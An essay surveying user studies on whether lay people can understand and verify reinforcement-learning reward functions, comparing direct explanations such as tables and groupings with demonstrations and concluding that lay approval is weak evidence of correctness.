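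Suppose X is the original description of a state, such as which square of a grid the robot stands on. Z is the group that the computer puts the square into, and Y is the reward for being there. The method chooses the groups that maximise

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

Each I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. I(Y; Z), which Sanneman and colleagues call informativeness, is how much the group reveals about the reward. I(X; Z), which they call complexity, is how much the group reveals about the exact square. The number β sets the penalty for complexity.

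A strip of four squares is enough to show how this works. Suppose their rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1, each square is equally likely, and β = 0.5:

| Grouping | Informativeness (bits) | Complexity (bits) | Informativeness − 0.5 × complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each square on its own | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The two good squares together, the two bad ones together | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two groups, each with one good and one bad square | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
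| All four squares together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best choice is to separate good squares from bad. Listing every square takes an extra bit and adds no information about the reward. If β rises above 1, the penalty for complexity is so large that the best choice is to put all the squares in one group, which gives no information about where the rewards are.

Real rewards seldom take only two values. On a larger grid, as β rises, the method merges squares with similar rewards, and the explanation changes from a detailed map to a few broad regions. The researchers measure the detail lost with a quantity called distortion, which is the average squared difference between each square's true reward and the best guess anyone could make from its group. That best guess is the group's average reward. In the strip, distortion is 0 when good squares are separated from bad ones, and 1 when each good square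 is paired with a bad one, because the best guess for every square is then 0, which is off by 1.

The two sensible-looking pairings in the strip have the same complexity but very different distortion. Because explanations can differ in this way, Sanneman and colleagues could study complexity and distortion separately. Besides grouping squares by reward, they had the computer group them by column or row, producing vertical or horizontal bands that had little to do with the reward. These bands could be as simple or as complicated as a good explanation, but people could learn much less from them about where the rewards were.

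### The grid and colour tasks

The first experiment used two five-by-five grids. On the "Manhattan" grid, one square had a reward of 1, and rewards fell by 0.33 with each step away from it, down to a minimum of −1. On the random grid, each square's reward was drawn at random between −1 and 1, so the rewards of neighbouring squares were unrelated.

Each participant saw one explanation per grid, a heat map that coloured the squares by group. Each grid had 15 possible maps, one for each combination of three ways of grouping and five levels of complexity. The maps had between one and eight regions. Participants ranked parts of the grid by reward and chose a route from start to goal. They then answered the six questions of the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. The researchers recruited 51 people through Prolific and analysed the answers of 45.

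In the second experiment, participants walked through a grid and collected coloured samples, whose value depended on how much blue was in their colour. Under the smooth reward function, more blue always meant a higher value. The jumpy one divided the range of blue into eight bands with scrambled values, so two almost identical colours could be worth 0.5 and −0.5. Another 47 people took part, and the analysis includes 45 of them.

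The researchers calculated Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls as another rises:

| Task | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, smooth reward | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
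| Colours, jumpy reward | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

People ranked the squares less accurately and chose worse routes when the grid maps were more distorted. The link between complexity and workload was clear only on the random grid, but it was statistically significant in both experiments when the researchers combined each experiment's two reward functions and accounted for differences between participants. On the grids, each extra bit of complexity added about 34 points to a workload score that started at about 80.

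A correlation of −0.97 is extremely strong for human data, but part of that strength comes from the experiment's design. People can't rank squares using information the map leaves out. If the map is all one colour, for example, someone who reads it correctly has no reason to rank one square above another. The result therefore suggests that people read the maps carefully and believed them, and that the quality of their rankings then depended largely on the quality of the maps.

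People did not rank the features well even when the map had no distortion, with an average score of 0.35 out of 1 on the line fitted to the grid results. Their routes were much better, with a fitted score of about 1 for an undistorted map and about 0.58 when distortion reached 0.2. On a small grid with the rewards marked on it, people could evidently find a good route without scoring well on the ranking.

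In the colour task, people's routes showed no reliable link with distortion, even when the researchers combined all the data. The researchers offer two explanations. First, some people found the best route by luck with an uninformative map, so the measure did not reliably distinguish understanding from guessing. Second, the heat map on the grids covered the same squares that people had to cross, but in the colour task it covered a chart of colours, so people had to look up each sample's value and carry it over to a separate grid before they could plan. Pilot studies had shown that people could solve both tasks, so the planning itself was not too hard for them.

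If the extra step caused the trouble, the gardener could have the same trouble, because her table of weights is also separate from the map of the park. She has to apply "−3 for flowers" to a map with forty flower beds and then compare routes. The colour task gives no good evidence that people who understand the table can do this. A designer could help by printing the reward for each square on the map.

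Sanneman and colleagues also found some signs that grouping works better when rewards vary smoothly. The link between distortion and feature ranking was stronger for the Manhattan grid than for the random grid, and slightly stronger for the smooth colour reward than for the jumpy one. This fits the idea that groups help most when they match distinctions people already make. "Squares near the fountain" is easier to remember than a group of seven scattered squares that happen to have similar rewards.

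### Complete explanations against shorter comparisons

An explanation can also be shorter if it builds on what a person already knows. Instead of a full table, the gardener might read "the same as last year's robot, except that the penalty for flowers is now 5". Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested this idea in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, though their explanations described policies rather than reward functions.

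Participants first memorised how a character called Alice moves through a maze. She goes up in one half and down in the other, and stays put if something blocks her way. They then used a decision tree, a branching chart of yes-or-no questions about a second agent's position, to predict that agent's next move. Every branch of a complete tree ended in an action, while some branches of a contrastive tree ended in "same as Alice". Small trees had four or five end points and large ones had nine or ten.

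People answered faster with a complete tree, whether large or small, than with a large contrastive one. When both trees were small, people rated the complete one as easier and answered faster with it, but the difference in speed fell just short of statistical significance. Even when the contrastive tree was much smaller than the complete one, people were not significantly faster with it and did not find it significantly easier. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% and did not differ significantly between the two kinds of tree.

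Forgetting Alice's rule doesn't seem to be the reason, because 98% of participants remembered it when the researchers checked. Narayanan and colleagues think keeping the rule in mind while reading the tree may have taken extra effort. They also expect contrastive explanations to do better when a complete explanation would be too big to follow.

This gives some support to showing people everything, at least while it all fits on a screen. But 36 of the 87 people who started the study failed its practice questions twice, and the researchers excluded them. The results therefore come from people who could learn to read a decision tree from brief instructions. Reading a policy is also easier than reading a reward function in one important way. A tree that ends in "go left" gives the agent's action directly, whereas someone with a table of rewards has to add up the rewards along whole journeys to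 work out the action.

### Nobody had to find a fault

The main objection to using these experiments as evidence that people can verify explanations is that they measured how well people could recall or use an explanation the researchers gave them. The researchers didn't ask participants whether the explanation accurately described the reward function, or whether the reward function was a good one.

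The information-bottleneck study comes closest, because some of its explanations were poor by design. Some participants saw the Manhattan grid divided into vertical bands, which hid most of the pattern of rewards. Such maps led to worse rankings and routes, but the researchers didn't ask anyone whether a map was misleading. Participants probably couldn't have known, because they had no other description of the rewards to compare it with, and a band's average can be accurate but reveal little about any square in it.

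People could score highly in these experiments while completely trusting a faulty explanation. A table printed from the code would at least show the gardener the −0.3, but she would still have to recognise it as a mistake, and none of the experiments tested whether people can do that either.

Grouping could make errors harder to spot. Suppose a typing error in the code gives −0.3 for flowers, while the lawn and hedges each get −3. In a full table, −0.3 looks out of place beside the other two. If a designer groups all three by hand as "care for the garden", the average is −2.1, which looks reasonable and hides the error. A computer that grouped by reward would be more likely to put flowers with gravel and other surfaces whose penalties are close to zero, which would give a gardener good reason to question the grouping. But a busy reviewer who prefers fewer, broader groups gives up some of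 the detail that would expose an error. The experiments measured how much work grouping saves but didn't count the errors it hides.

Sanneman and colleagues acknowledge that grouped explanations may be less faithful, but argue that they can still be better than no explanation. They also ask who would control how much detail each user gets. A designer who controls it and wants quick approval would find a coarse explanation convenient.

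The experiments also did not involve the participants' own preferences. In the grid task, the researchers assigned the rewards, and participants did well by maximising them. Someone who approves a real reward function has to compare it with her own priorities. Sanneman and colleagues assumed a single fixed reward function throughout, and they say their framework alone is not enough when users care about different things.

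That comparison can be difficult even when the full function is visible. Writing about professional reinforcement-learning developers in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) consider it as hard to judge whether a reward function is correct as to design one. A non-specialist who sees the same function has no obvious advantage, except that it may be meant to capture her own preferences.

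Supporters of direct explanation can fairly reply that the gardener can't object to a weight she hasn't understood. These experiments suggest that people can understand and use a short list of meaningful weights. It is less certain that they would object to a wrong one. Siu and colleagues found an affirmation bias, so a person may read every number in a table correctly and still approve one that is ten times too small.

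## The case for showing people the behaviour a reward produces

A gardener who overlooks the −0.3 penalty in a table might still notice its effects in the park. Ignoring discounting, the delivery robot with that penalty drives over six squares of tulips in a row rather than take two extra steps, and she can object to that without doing any arithmetic.

People judge behaviour all the time but rarely judge a list of weights. Huang and colleagues describe a self-driving car that brakes suddenly to merge behind another car. A passenger who knows that the car is defensive will expect this, even if she couldn't assign numbers to safety or efficiency. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) compares watching an agent to scouting in sport, where agencies prepare videos of games to show players' skills.

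People who watch the behaviour also don't have to work out the robot's plan themselves, as they do with a reward table. The gardener had the correct numbers but worked out the wrong route because they didn't know about the locked gate. A video of the robot in the real park would have shown it crossing the flowers. A video also works when a neural network computes the reward and there are no readable features to list.

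The Pac-Man experiment by Towers and colleagues gives this view some support. People identified an agent's goal nearly twice as often from a video of similar decisions as from a written description of its next action. But Sanneman and Shah got their best results by describing features. How well showing behaviour works probably depends a lot on which behaviour people see, because a robot can run for hours without doing anything informative.

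### Choosing demonstrations that reveal the objective

A car on an empty motorway keeps to its lane at the speed limit whether its reward function favours efficiency or distance from other cars, so watching it there reveals nothing about the trade-off. Huang and colleagues therefore have a computer choose which situations to show the viewer, using a model of how the viewer learns.

In the model, the viewer starts with many possible sets of weights θ in mind, each with some probability. She revises these probabilities after every journey ξ that she watches:

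P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

The factor P(ξ | θ) is how likely the journey ξ would seem to her if the robot had the weights θ. The computer has the robot's true weights, so it can try many situations, work out the robot's best journey in each, and keep the one that most raises the probability of the true weights. It adds more situations in the same way until it has ten or until no other situation would raise that probability further.

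Suppose the gardener knows that the delivery robot earns 10 for a delivery and loses 1 for each step, but doesn't know the flower penalty p, which is 3. Three deliveries would teach her different amounts:

| Delivery | What the robot does | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No flowers anywhere near | Takes the shortest route | Nothing about p |
| Four steps across one flower square, or eight around it | Crosses | p is at most 4 |
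| Four steps across one flower square, or six around it | Goes around | p is at least 2 |

The delivery with the six-step detour would also expose the programmer's typing error. With a penalty of 0.3, crossing returns 5.7 and going around returns 4, so the robot would cross. The delivery with the eight-step detour would not expose it, because the robot crosses there with either penalty.

These conclusions assume the gardener can tell exactly which route is best for every possible p. If p were 4.5, crossing on the eight-step delivery would return 1.5 and going around would return 2. Someone who can't distinguish routes half a point apart would see the robot cross and still think p might be 4.5.

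Huang and colleagues built several models of such imprecise viewers. In some, the viewer rules out a set of weights only if the best journey under those weights is far enough from the one she saw. In others, she rules nothing out, but considers a set of weights less likely the farther its best journey is from the one she saw. "Far" could mean a large loss of reward, a large physical distance between the two paths, or a different strategy, such as merging in front of another car instead of behind it.

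A driving study compared these models by testing how well people could anticipate the car in new situations. People made significantly better predictions from examples chosen with one of the imprecise models than from examples chosen for a perfect reasoner. The other imprecise models did about as well as the perfect one. People also predicted better when the examples covered all the car's strategies, such as cutting in front of other drivers and braking to merge behind them. The best results came from combining an imprecise model with a rule that encouraged this coverage.

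The method assumes that the viewer already knows which features affect the reward. A gardener who watches the robot go around the tulips may think that it avoids damaging plants in general, even though its reward function has no entry for hedges. Every demonstration in the table is consistent with her mistake.

### Summaries of the moments when a mistake costs most

Amir and Amir take a different approach to choosing behaviour. Their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, looks for states in which a wrong action would cost the agent a lot. It uses the agent's Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the return that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and worst actions there:

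I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps a short list of the most important states so far. When it finds a more important state, it drops the least important one on the list. It also saves some of what happened before and after each state, because a single frame means little without context. In the experiment, a summary contained five clips of 40 states each, taken from 50 simulated games. A variant of the algorithm compares each new state with the most similar one already on the list, so the summary doesn't fill up with near-identical clips.

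Participants watched summaries of Ms. Pac-Man agents of varying skill and chose one to play on their behalf. They were significantly more likely to pick the better agent after watching HIGHLIGHTS summaries than after watching random clips or the first clips of play, and a variant of HIGHLIGHTS improved their choices further. People can evidently judge an agent's behaviour from a few minutes of well-chosen video, at least in a game whose aim they know. But the study tested whether they could recognise skill, and a skilful agent can have a bad reward function.

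Amir and Amir want a summary to show states that the viewer considers important, but their formula measures importance to the agent. Almost anywhere in the park, the robot loses 2 points by stepping in the wrong direction and back. At the start of the delivery with the eight-step detour, the robot can head for the flowers and get a return of 3, begin the detour and get 2, or take a wrong step first and get 1. The gap between best and worst is again 2. The decision the gardener cares about most therefore scores no higher than any other, and HIGHLIGHTS could easily leave it out.

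### Splitting the expected return into parts

A video of the robot crossing the tulips doesn't show why it crossed. Reward decomposition adds some of the reasons by splitting each Q-value by type of reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Here each c is one type, and the agent learns a separate forecast for each. On the same delivery, with no discounting, the forecasts would be:

| Type of reward | Through the flowers | Around the flowers |
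|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +10 | +10 |
| Steps | −4 | −8 |
| Flowers | −3 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 2 |

The gardener can see that the robot counts the flowers against the shorter route but gives more weight to the four extra steps on the longer one. She doesn't need to add anything up, because the robot's forecasts cover the whole journey.

Anderson and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 124 students in a laboratory. An agent in a simple strategy game had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted each choice and then saw what the agent did. One group saw only the agent's choices. A second also saw reward bars like the columns above, a third instead saw saliency maps of the parts of the game that most affected the agent's forecasts, and a fourth saw both bars and maps. The researchers then scored each participant's final description of how the agent made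 decisions.

Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group, which saw neither (p = 0.005). People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher than everyone else (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps fell short of significance (p = 0.086). So the bars probably helped, but many of the people who saw them also saw the maps.

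The explanations helped much less with predictions, which did not improve over the 14 decisions in any group. When the agent did something counterintuitive, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than guessing. At three other decision points, accuracy was lowest among people with both explanations and highest among people with neither. Some people with both complained of having too much to take in. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

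Anderson and colleagues also came across something close to a test of whether participants could spot a fault. The trained agent almost never attacked its own side, but its reward bars showed large expected penalties for damage to friendly units, even when it was attacking an enemy. The researchers traced this to training, when the agent sometimes acted at random to explore and hit friendly units by accident. Its forecasts still allowed for those accidents after the random actions had stopped. Eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had seen reward bars.

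This favours the reward bars, because nobody noticed the fault from the behaviour alone. But most people who saw the bars missed it too, although the researchers hadn't asked them to look for faults. The fault also shows that the agent's forecasts, which the bars display, can be wrong even when the reward function is fine. A reader who thought the bars showed the reward function itself would have wrongly blamed the reward function.

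### Showing what the agent could have done instead

Another way to explain a choice is to show the alternative. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) does this with a method called COViz. At each moment of a simulated drive on a motorway, the program makes the car take its second-best action once, then lets it drive on as usual for seven steps. The viewer sees both outcomes in one video, with a red rectangle marking where the car would have gone. A summary shows the four moments at which the two outcomes differ most in value to the agent.

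The researchers trained three cars with different rewards for driving fast, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. One of them, for instance, earned 8 for the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speed. Participants watched four scenes of each car and said which of two things it cared about more. In the first study, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three kinds, each with a different car. These are the average proportions of correct answers:

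| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Video summary only | 0.31 | Not tested |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In both studies, combining the two explanations worked significantly better than using either alone. The combination helped most with the car whose two most important rewards tended to occur together, which made it hard to tell from the car's behaviour which mattered more.

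The scores for single explanations are less impressive. Amitai and colleagues describe them as better than random, but their example question asks people to choose between two rewards. If all the questions were like that, guessing would score 0.5, and people scored below that with the plain summary and slightly below that with one explanation. They may have drawn confident but wrong conclusions from what they saw. When the researchers showed scenes typical of the drive instead of specially chosen ones, and those scenes happened to be uninformative, only the combination scored above 0.5.

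Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what helped them. In the first study, they were most satisfied with the plain summary, at 5.4 out of 7, although the differences were not significant. In the second, 57% ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last. Amitai and colleagues suspect the combination was tiring to use.

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) train an extra model for each source of reward to learn how strongly that source affects each part of the environment. When a user asks why the agent didn't go another way, their program compares the two routes and explains the difference in a sentence, such as one saying that the other route passes close to the dangerous blue objects.

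In their first experiment, 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a goal. The researchers chose the dangerous object only after each participant's first prediction, so that everyone started with a mistake to correct. Of the people given these explanations, 85.7% got both of the next two predictions right, compared with 55% of those given no explanation. The figure was 63.2% for people shown a heat map of the agent's expected returns and 66.7% for people shown the average expected return for each route. These explanations did significantly better than no explanation, but their advantage over the other two kinds was not statistically significant.

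The sentences were useful because they named the source of the danger, which viewers would have to work out for themselves from a video alone. But the sentences come from the extra models, not the agent itself. Those models predicted the agent's actions correctly 72% of the time, and more often where the rewards had a strong influence. Alabdulkarim and colleagues didn't test whether participants would notice a wrong sentence.

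### Pairs of journeys with their rewards

The methods described so far explain what an agent does. Wehner and colleagues wanted to explain a learned reward function directly, and did so by attaching rewards to behaviour. Each explanation shows part of a journey and an alternative from the same starting point, with the average reward per step for both.

Their program searches for alternatives that score well on six criteria. The two journeys should be similar but earn very different rewards, so that the viewer can tell what made the difference. The pair should start when the agent strongly prefers some actions over others, and show something earlier pairs did not. The alternative should be something an agent trained on this reward might plausibly do, and both journeys should be short.

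The researchers tested the pairs on a neural network instead of a human reader. They learned a reward function from demonstrations in a small simulated building, where an agent rescues people from a fire. They then trained the network on 800 pairs, each described by 46 measurements, such as the average distance from some object. The network's predictions of the rewards for new journeys had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the reward function's true outputs. Networks trained on randomly generated pairs did much worse.

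This shows that the pairs contain usable information about the reward function and that careful selection increases it, but not that a person could extract it. A gardener won't study 800 pairs or keep 46 measurements in mind. The network also had no preferences of its own and no expectation that the reward function would be correct, so its results don't show whether a person would object to a bad one. Wehner and colleagues say they have not proved anything about human readers. They also expect people to need different pairs, since shortness hardly helped the network but may well help a person. They tested one reward function in one environment, and noise in that function may explain some of the gap between 0.60 and 1.

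Short pairs can also mislead people. On the delivery with the six-step detour, the robot goes around the flowers, because the detour returns 4 and crossing returns 3. If a pair compares only the first four steps of each route, the route through the flowers averages a reward of 0.75 per step and the detour averages −1, because it hasn't reached the address yet. Both averages are correct, but a gardener who sees them would expect the robot to cross the flowers.

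### Judging whether a change made things worse

Most of these studies didn't require participants to reject anything. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) comes much closer to testing validation. Its 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with patches of lava, and corrected its moves. The system then replaced the agent's policy with the one from a ready-made set that agreed best with the corrections. Participants decided five times whether to keep the new policy or go back to the old one.

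The new policy was sometimes worse, and the researchers told participants that this could happen. What people saw before deciding depended on their group:

- One group only read that the agent had changed, and had to accept the new policy.
- Another group watched the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected.
- A third group watched the two policies on a random board.
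- The last group watched them on a board where their scores differed most, which the researchers call a salient contrast.

When the new policy was worse on average across 18 boards, people who saw the salient contrast made the right choice 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected did so 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Solomon and colleagues conclude that people tend to assume their feedback has helped, and that a well-chosen contrast counteracts this.

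Optimism may explain only part of the 42.0%. Where participants had to accept every change, the new policy was better on the corrected board in 74% of cases, but better across all the boards in only 65%. Some changes must therefore have looked good on the one board that people saw and been harmful elsewhere. Someone who accepted such a change might have judged the video correctly, but the video was a poor sample of what the agent would do.

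Participants rated the two kinds of demonstration about equally. If anything, they thought the corrected board showed more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent. A company that chose its demonstrations by user satisfaction would have no reason to prefer the kind that helped people catch bad changes.

This is good evidence that ordinary people can reject bad behaviour when they see the right examples. The main difficulty is finding those examples outside a laboratory. The researchers chose the most revealing board by comparing scores under the reward function that participants had learned in a tutorial. In the park, this comparison would require the gardener's true reward function, and anybody who had that could give it to the robot. A program could instead look for places where the old and new routes differ most, but some of those differences would not matter to the gardener.

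### What people infer from watching

Demonstrations work only if people draw the right conclusions from them. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examines what observers conclude when they watch an agent learn. In interviews, nine people described what they thought was happening as they watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes in the ice. Five of them had some exposure to reinforcement learning.

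Some said that the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward function contained nothing about safety. This was a sensible reading of what they saw, because an agent that falls into a hole never reaches the exit, so one rewarded only for reaching the exit also avoids the holes. The two goals would lead to different behaviour only if the agent could climb out of a hole. If falling in and climbing out then got it to the exit sooner, it would do so, which would surprise an observer who believed that it valued safety.

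In a second study, 34 people watched videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm that pushed a box of medication across a table. Their estimates of how much each robot had learned rose over time, roughly in line with its real progress. Early on, some observers commented that the robot was trying to learn about its surroundings or didn't know enough yet. Almost none did by the last videos.

The reward function was the same throughout, so the observers' ideas about the robot's goals changed because its skill changed. Hilpert and colleagues had also explained the rewards to them beforehand, so they weren't judging from behaviour alone. Even so, some thought the arm had extra aims, such as placing the box safely for the patient, when its reward depended on distance and on completing the delivery. Neither study measured how often people named the goal correctly, so the results show what kinds of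 mistakes occur but not how common they are.

### When behaviour hides the reward

Several reward functions can fit everything a person has seen. Any flower penalty between 2 and 4 fits all three deliveries the gardener watched. But if a route crosses two flower squares and the detour adds six steps, a robot with a penalty of 2.5 will cross and one with a penalty of 3.5 will go around.

Defenders of demonstrations can reply that someone should then show her that route. If the park has no such route, they can say the difference is harmless, because the numbers in a reward function matter only because of the behaviour they produce. This reply works as long as the robot stays in this park and the park stays the same. If the council plants a new flower bed or uses the same reward function in another park, her remaining uncertainty matters again, and a table with the exact penalty would have removed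 it. One side may therefore be thinking of someone who is approving a particular robot in a particular place, and the other of someone who is approving a reward function for general use.

Rare situations, such as a picnic blanket in the robot's path, are harder to show. HIGHLIGHTS would not help, because this robot loses no more reward by driving over a blanket than over grass, so its Q-values don't mark the blanket as important. Videos of ordinary play would not have revealed the faulty rule in Michaud and colleagues' network either.

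Simulation partly solves this problem. A designer can add a blanket to a simulated park far more easily than wait for one to appear in the real park, and can test thousands of layouts overnight. But someone has to think of including a blanket. A person who knows the park may be better at this than a programmer, which is a reason to involve her before anyone chooses the demonstrations. Wehner and colleagues expect coverage to be particularly difficult for their own method in large and complex environments.

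Behaviour can also misrepresent the reward function when training has gone badly or isn't finished. A half-trained version of the dust-collecting robot might not have learned to dump its dust. It would clean the floor, and anyone who watched it would approve. With more training, it would earn more reward but clean less well. Conversely, a clumsy robot might flatten the tulips despite an excellent reward function, and the gardener might then reject the function.

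In a small enough world, a computer can calculate the best behaviour, and showing people that instead of the trained agent's behaviour avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues' demonstrations assume optimal behaviour of this kind. For larger tasks nobody can calculate it, and defenders can say that people should approve the agent they will actually get, and check again whenever it changes. That policy is reasonable, but it requires people to give their approval repeatedly. Participants in Solomon and colleagues' study had to do this five times in about 25 minutes, and how well they did depended heavily on which board someone else had chosen to show them.

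## The case that lay approval is not verification

Sceptics can accept that people are able to read a short table or learn from a well-chosen video. They worry that once the gardener approves the reward function, everybody else will treat it as checked. If she would also have approved most faulty functions, her approval is weak evidence that this one is sound, however carefully she read.

A lay reviewer's approval could do harm if it replaces a better check. A company with her signature may skip a day of simulation, and a programmer who knows that someone else will read the explanation may read it less carefully. So it matters how often she would have answered differently if the explanation or the reward function had been wrong.

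### How much an approval is worth

Imagine a reviewer who rejects 40% of faulty explanations and accepts 80% of sound ones. She has some skill, because she is twice as likely to reject a faulty explanation as a sound one. Suppose she reviews 100 explanations, 10 of them faulty:

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

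She approves 78 explanations, and 6 of those are faulty. That is a fault rate of 7.7%, compared with 10% among all the explanations she reviewed, so relying on her approval is only slightly safer than picking an explanation at random. She also rejects 18 sound explanations.

If f is the fault rate at the start, d is the share of faulty explanations she rejects, and a is the share of sound ones she accepts, the fault rate among the approved explanations is

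f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)a]

To bring this down to 1% while still accepting 80% of the sound explanations, she would have to reject about 93% of the faulty ones.

The gardener's rejections are more informative than her approvals. Of the 22 explanations she rejects, 4 are faulty, or 18%, nearly twice the starting rate. A sceptic can therefore take her objections seriously without being much reassured by her approval.

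Real people have produced numbers very similar to those of the imaginary reviewer, who may seem unfairly careless. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. The problems came from a difficult engineering entrance exam, so that participants could follow an explanation but would struggle to find the answer themselves. The gardener is in much the same position when she reads a sentence about the reward function and can't see the code.

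One group also read an argument in favour of each answer, written by a second language model. They approved 75% of the correct answers, and their overall accuracy of 58.3% implies that they rejected about 42% of the wrong ones. If they judged at the same rates a set in which only 10% of the answers were wrong, 8.0% of the answers they approved would be wrong.

People who saw the answers without any argument rejected about 47% of the wrong ones but approved only 61% of the correct ones. The arguments therefore made people more likely to approve answers in general, with a larger increase for correct answers. Each group had only 25 people, so I would not make much of small differences between them. People may also approve more readily when they expect most answers to be right, and they would then catch even fewer errors.

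Expertise in the subject doesn't guarantee much better results. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts objected to 44% of the errors and to 10% of the correct assessments. At those rates, if 10% of all assessments were faulty, 6.5% of the ones that drew no objection would still be faulty. The experts also rarely revised their own ratings, even though they often seemed to recognise that the AI's output was wrong.

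### Judging a robot's rules

Exam answers and teaching videos are very different from reward functions. The closest tests of whether people can check an agent's instructions use signal temporal logic. A specification might require an agent to reach a flag within the first ten steps and to stay away from its opponents at every step until then. Researchers have often described such specifications as easy to interpret. Siu and colleagues looked for evidence and found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, but none had tested it on anyone other than the authors.

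In their own experiment, in 2023, the 62 participants judged specifications for a blue team in a game of capture the flag. The blue agents had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into the red agents, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 cases from a set of 60 and chose one of three answers for each:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that obeys it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can obey it.
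- It is invalid, because some plans that obey it lose.

On average, people answered 45% of the cases correctly, although they earned extra money for each correct answer. Guessing at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time, but half of the specifications were valid, so somebody who chose "valid" every time without reading anything would have scored about 50%.

This comparison is a little harsh, because a person who realised that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit. People would therefore probably have rejected a larger share of the bad specifications than the share they answered correctly.

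Unfamiliar symbols don't seem to explain the low scores. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. This suggests that putting a reward function into plain words isn't enough to make it checkable. Longer and more deeply nested specifications didn't lead to significantly more errors either, though the results leaned slightly in that direction.

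### Affirmation bias

The average combines very different results for sound and dangerous specifications. Participants were right about valid specifications much more often than not, but they were usually wrong, by a wide margin, about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Both differences were large for an experiment of this kind, at 0.82 standard deviations for valid specifications and 1.12 for those that allowed a loss.

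Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They connect it with older psychological findings that people take longer to process negative information and like to avoid mental effort. They also suggest that participants may have stopped as soon as they found one winning plan.

That last explanation would account for the whole pattern without any desire to please or to agree. Suppose that 1 in every 20 plans allowed by a specification loses, and that a participant tries three plans at random. There is a 0.95³, or about 86%, chance that all three win, in which case she wrongly answers "valid". When the specification is valid, the same method always gives the right answer. To have a 95% chance of finding a losing plan, she would have to try 59 plans.

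People don't choose plans at random, and someone trying to lose will find a losing plan sooner. But the example shows why it is much easier to be right about a sound specification than a flawed one. One bad plan is enough to reject a specification, but a proper approval has to account for every plan. Most people who approve one have looked at a few cases and assumed that the rest are similar.

Siu and colleagues found a related pattern when they reanalysed another team's data on people with some training in logic, who had judged whether a single course of events fitted a formula. These people were more accurate overall but had more trouble with cases that did not fit than with cases that did. Similarly, people who correct an agent's behaviour tend to assume their feedback has helped.

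### Confidence and familiarity

In the 2023 experiment, counting only the approvals that people felt sure about would have done almost nothing to make the process more reliable. Participants were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but only by 0.09 standard deviations.

Choosing reviewers who know the notation would have improved accuracy somewhat more. Siu and colleagues compared 13 people familiar with formal methods to 49 who were not. Participants with greater familiarity tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and scores varied widely within the familiar group. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave each of the three answers, so there is no clear sign that familiarity made people more willing to reject.

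Familiar participants were also very confident, about equally so whether right or wrong. The less familiar group was slightly more confident when right. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a similar difference in the familiar group, but there is no evidence in the data that an expert's confidence is a better guide to correctness than a beginner's.

### Making people construct examples

If people approve bad specifications because they consider too few plans, making them work through some might help. Hurley and colleagues tested this in their 2024 experiment by having some of the 55 participants draw routes before they answered. The agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent. Each participant judged ten specifications as either valid or invalid.

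A control group simply answered. Two other groups drew routes, and in one of them a program rejected any that broke the rules. The results were:

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, unchecked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, checked by a program | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. People who drew routes spent about twice as long on the task with no clear benefit. In the group without checking, 34% of the drawn routes broke the rules.

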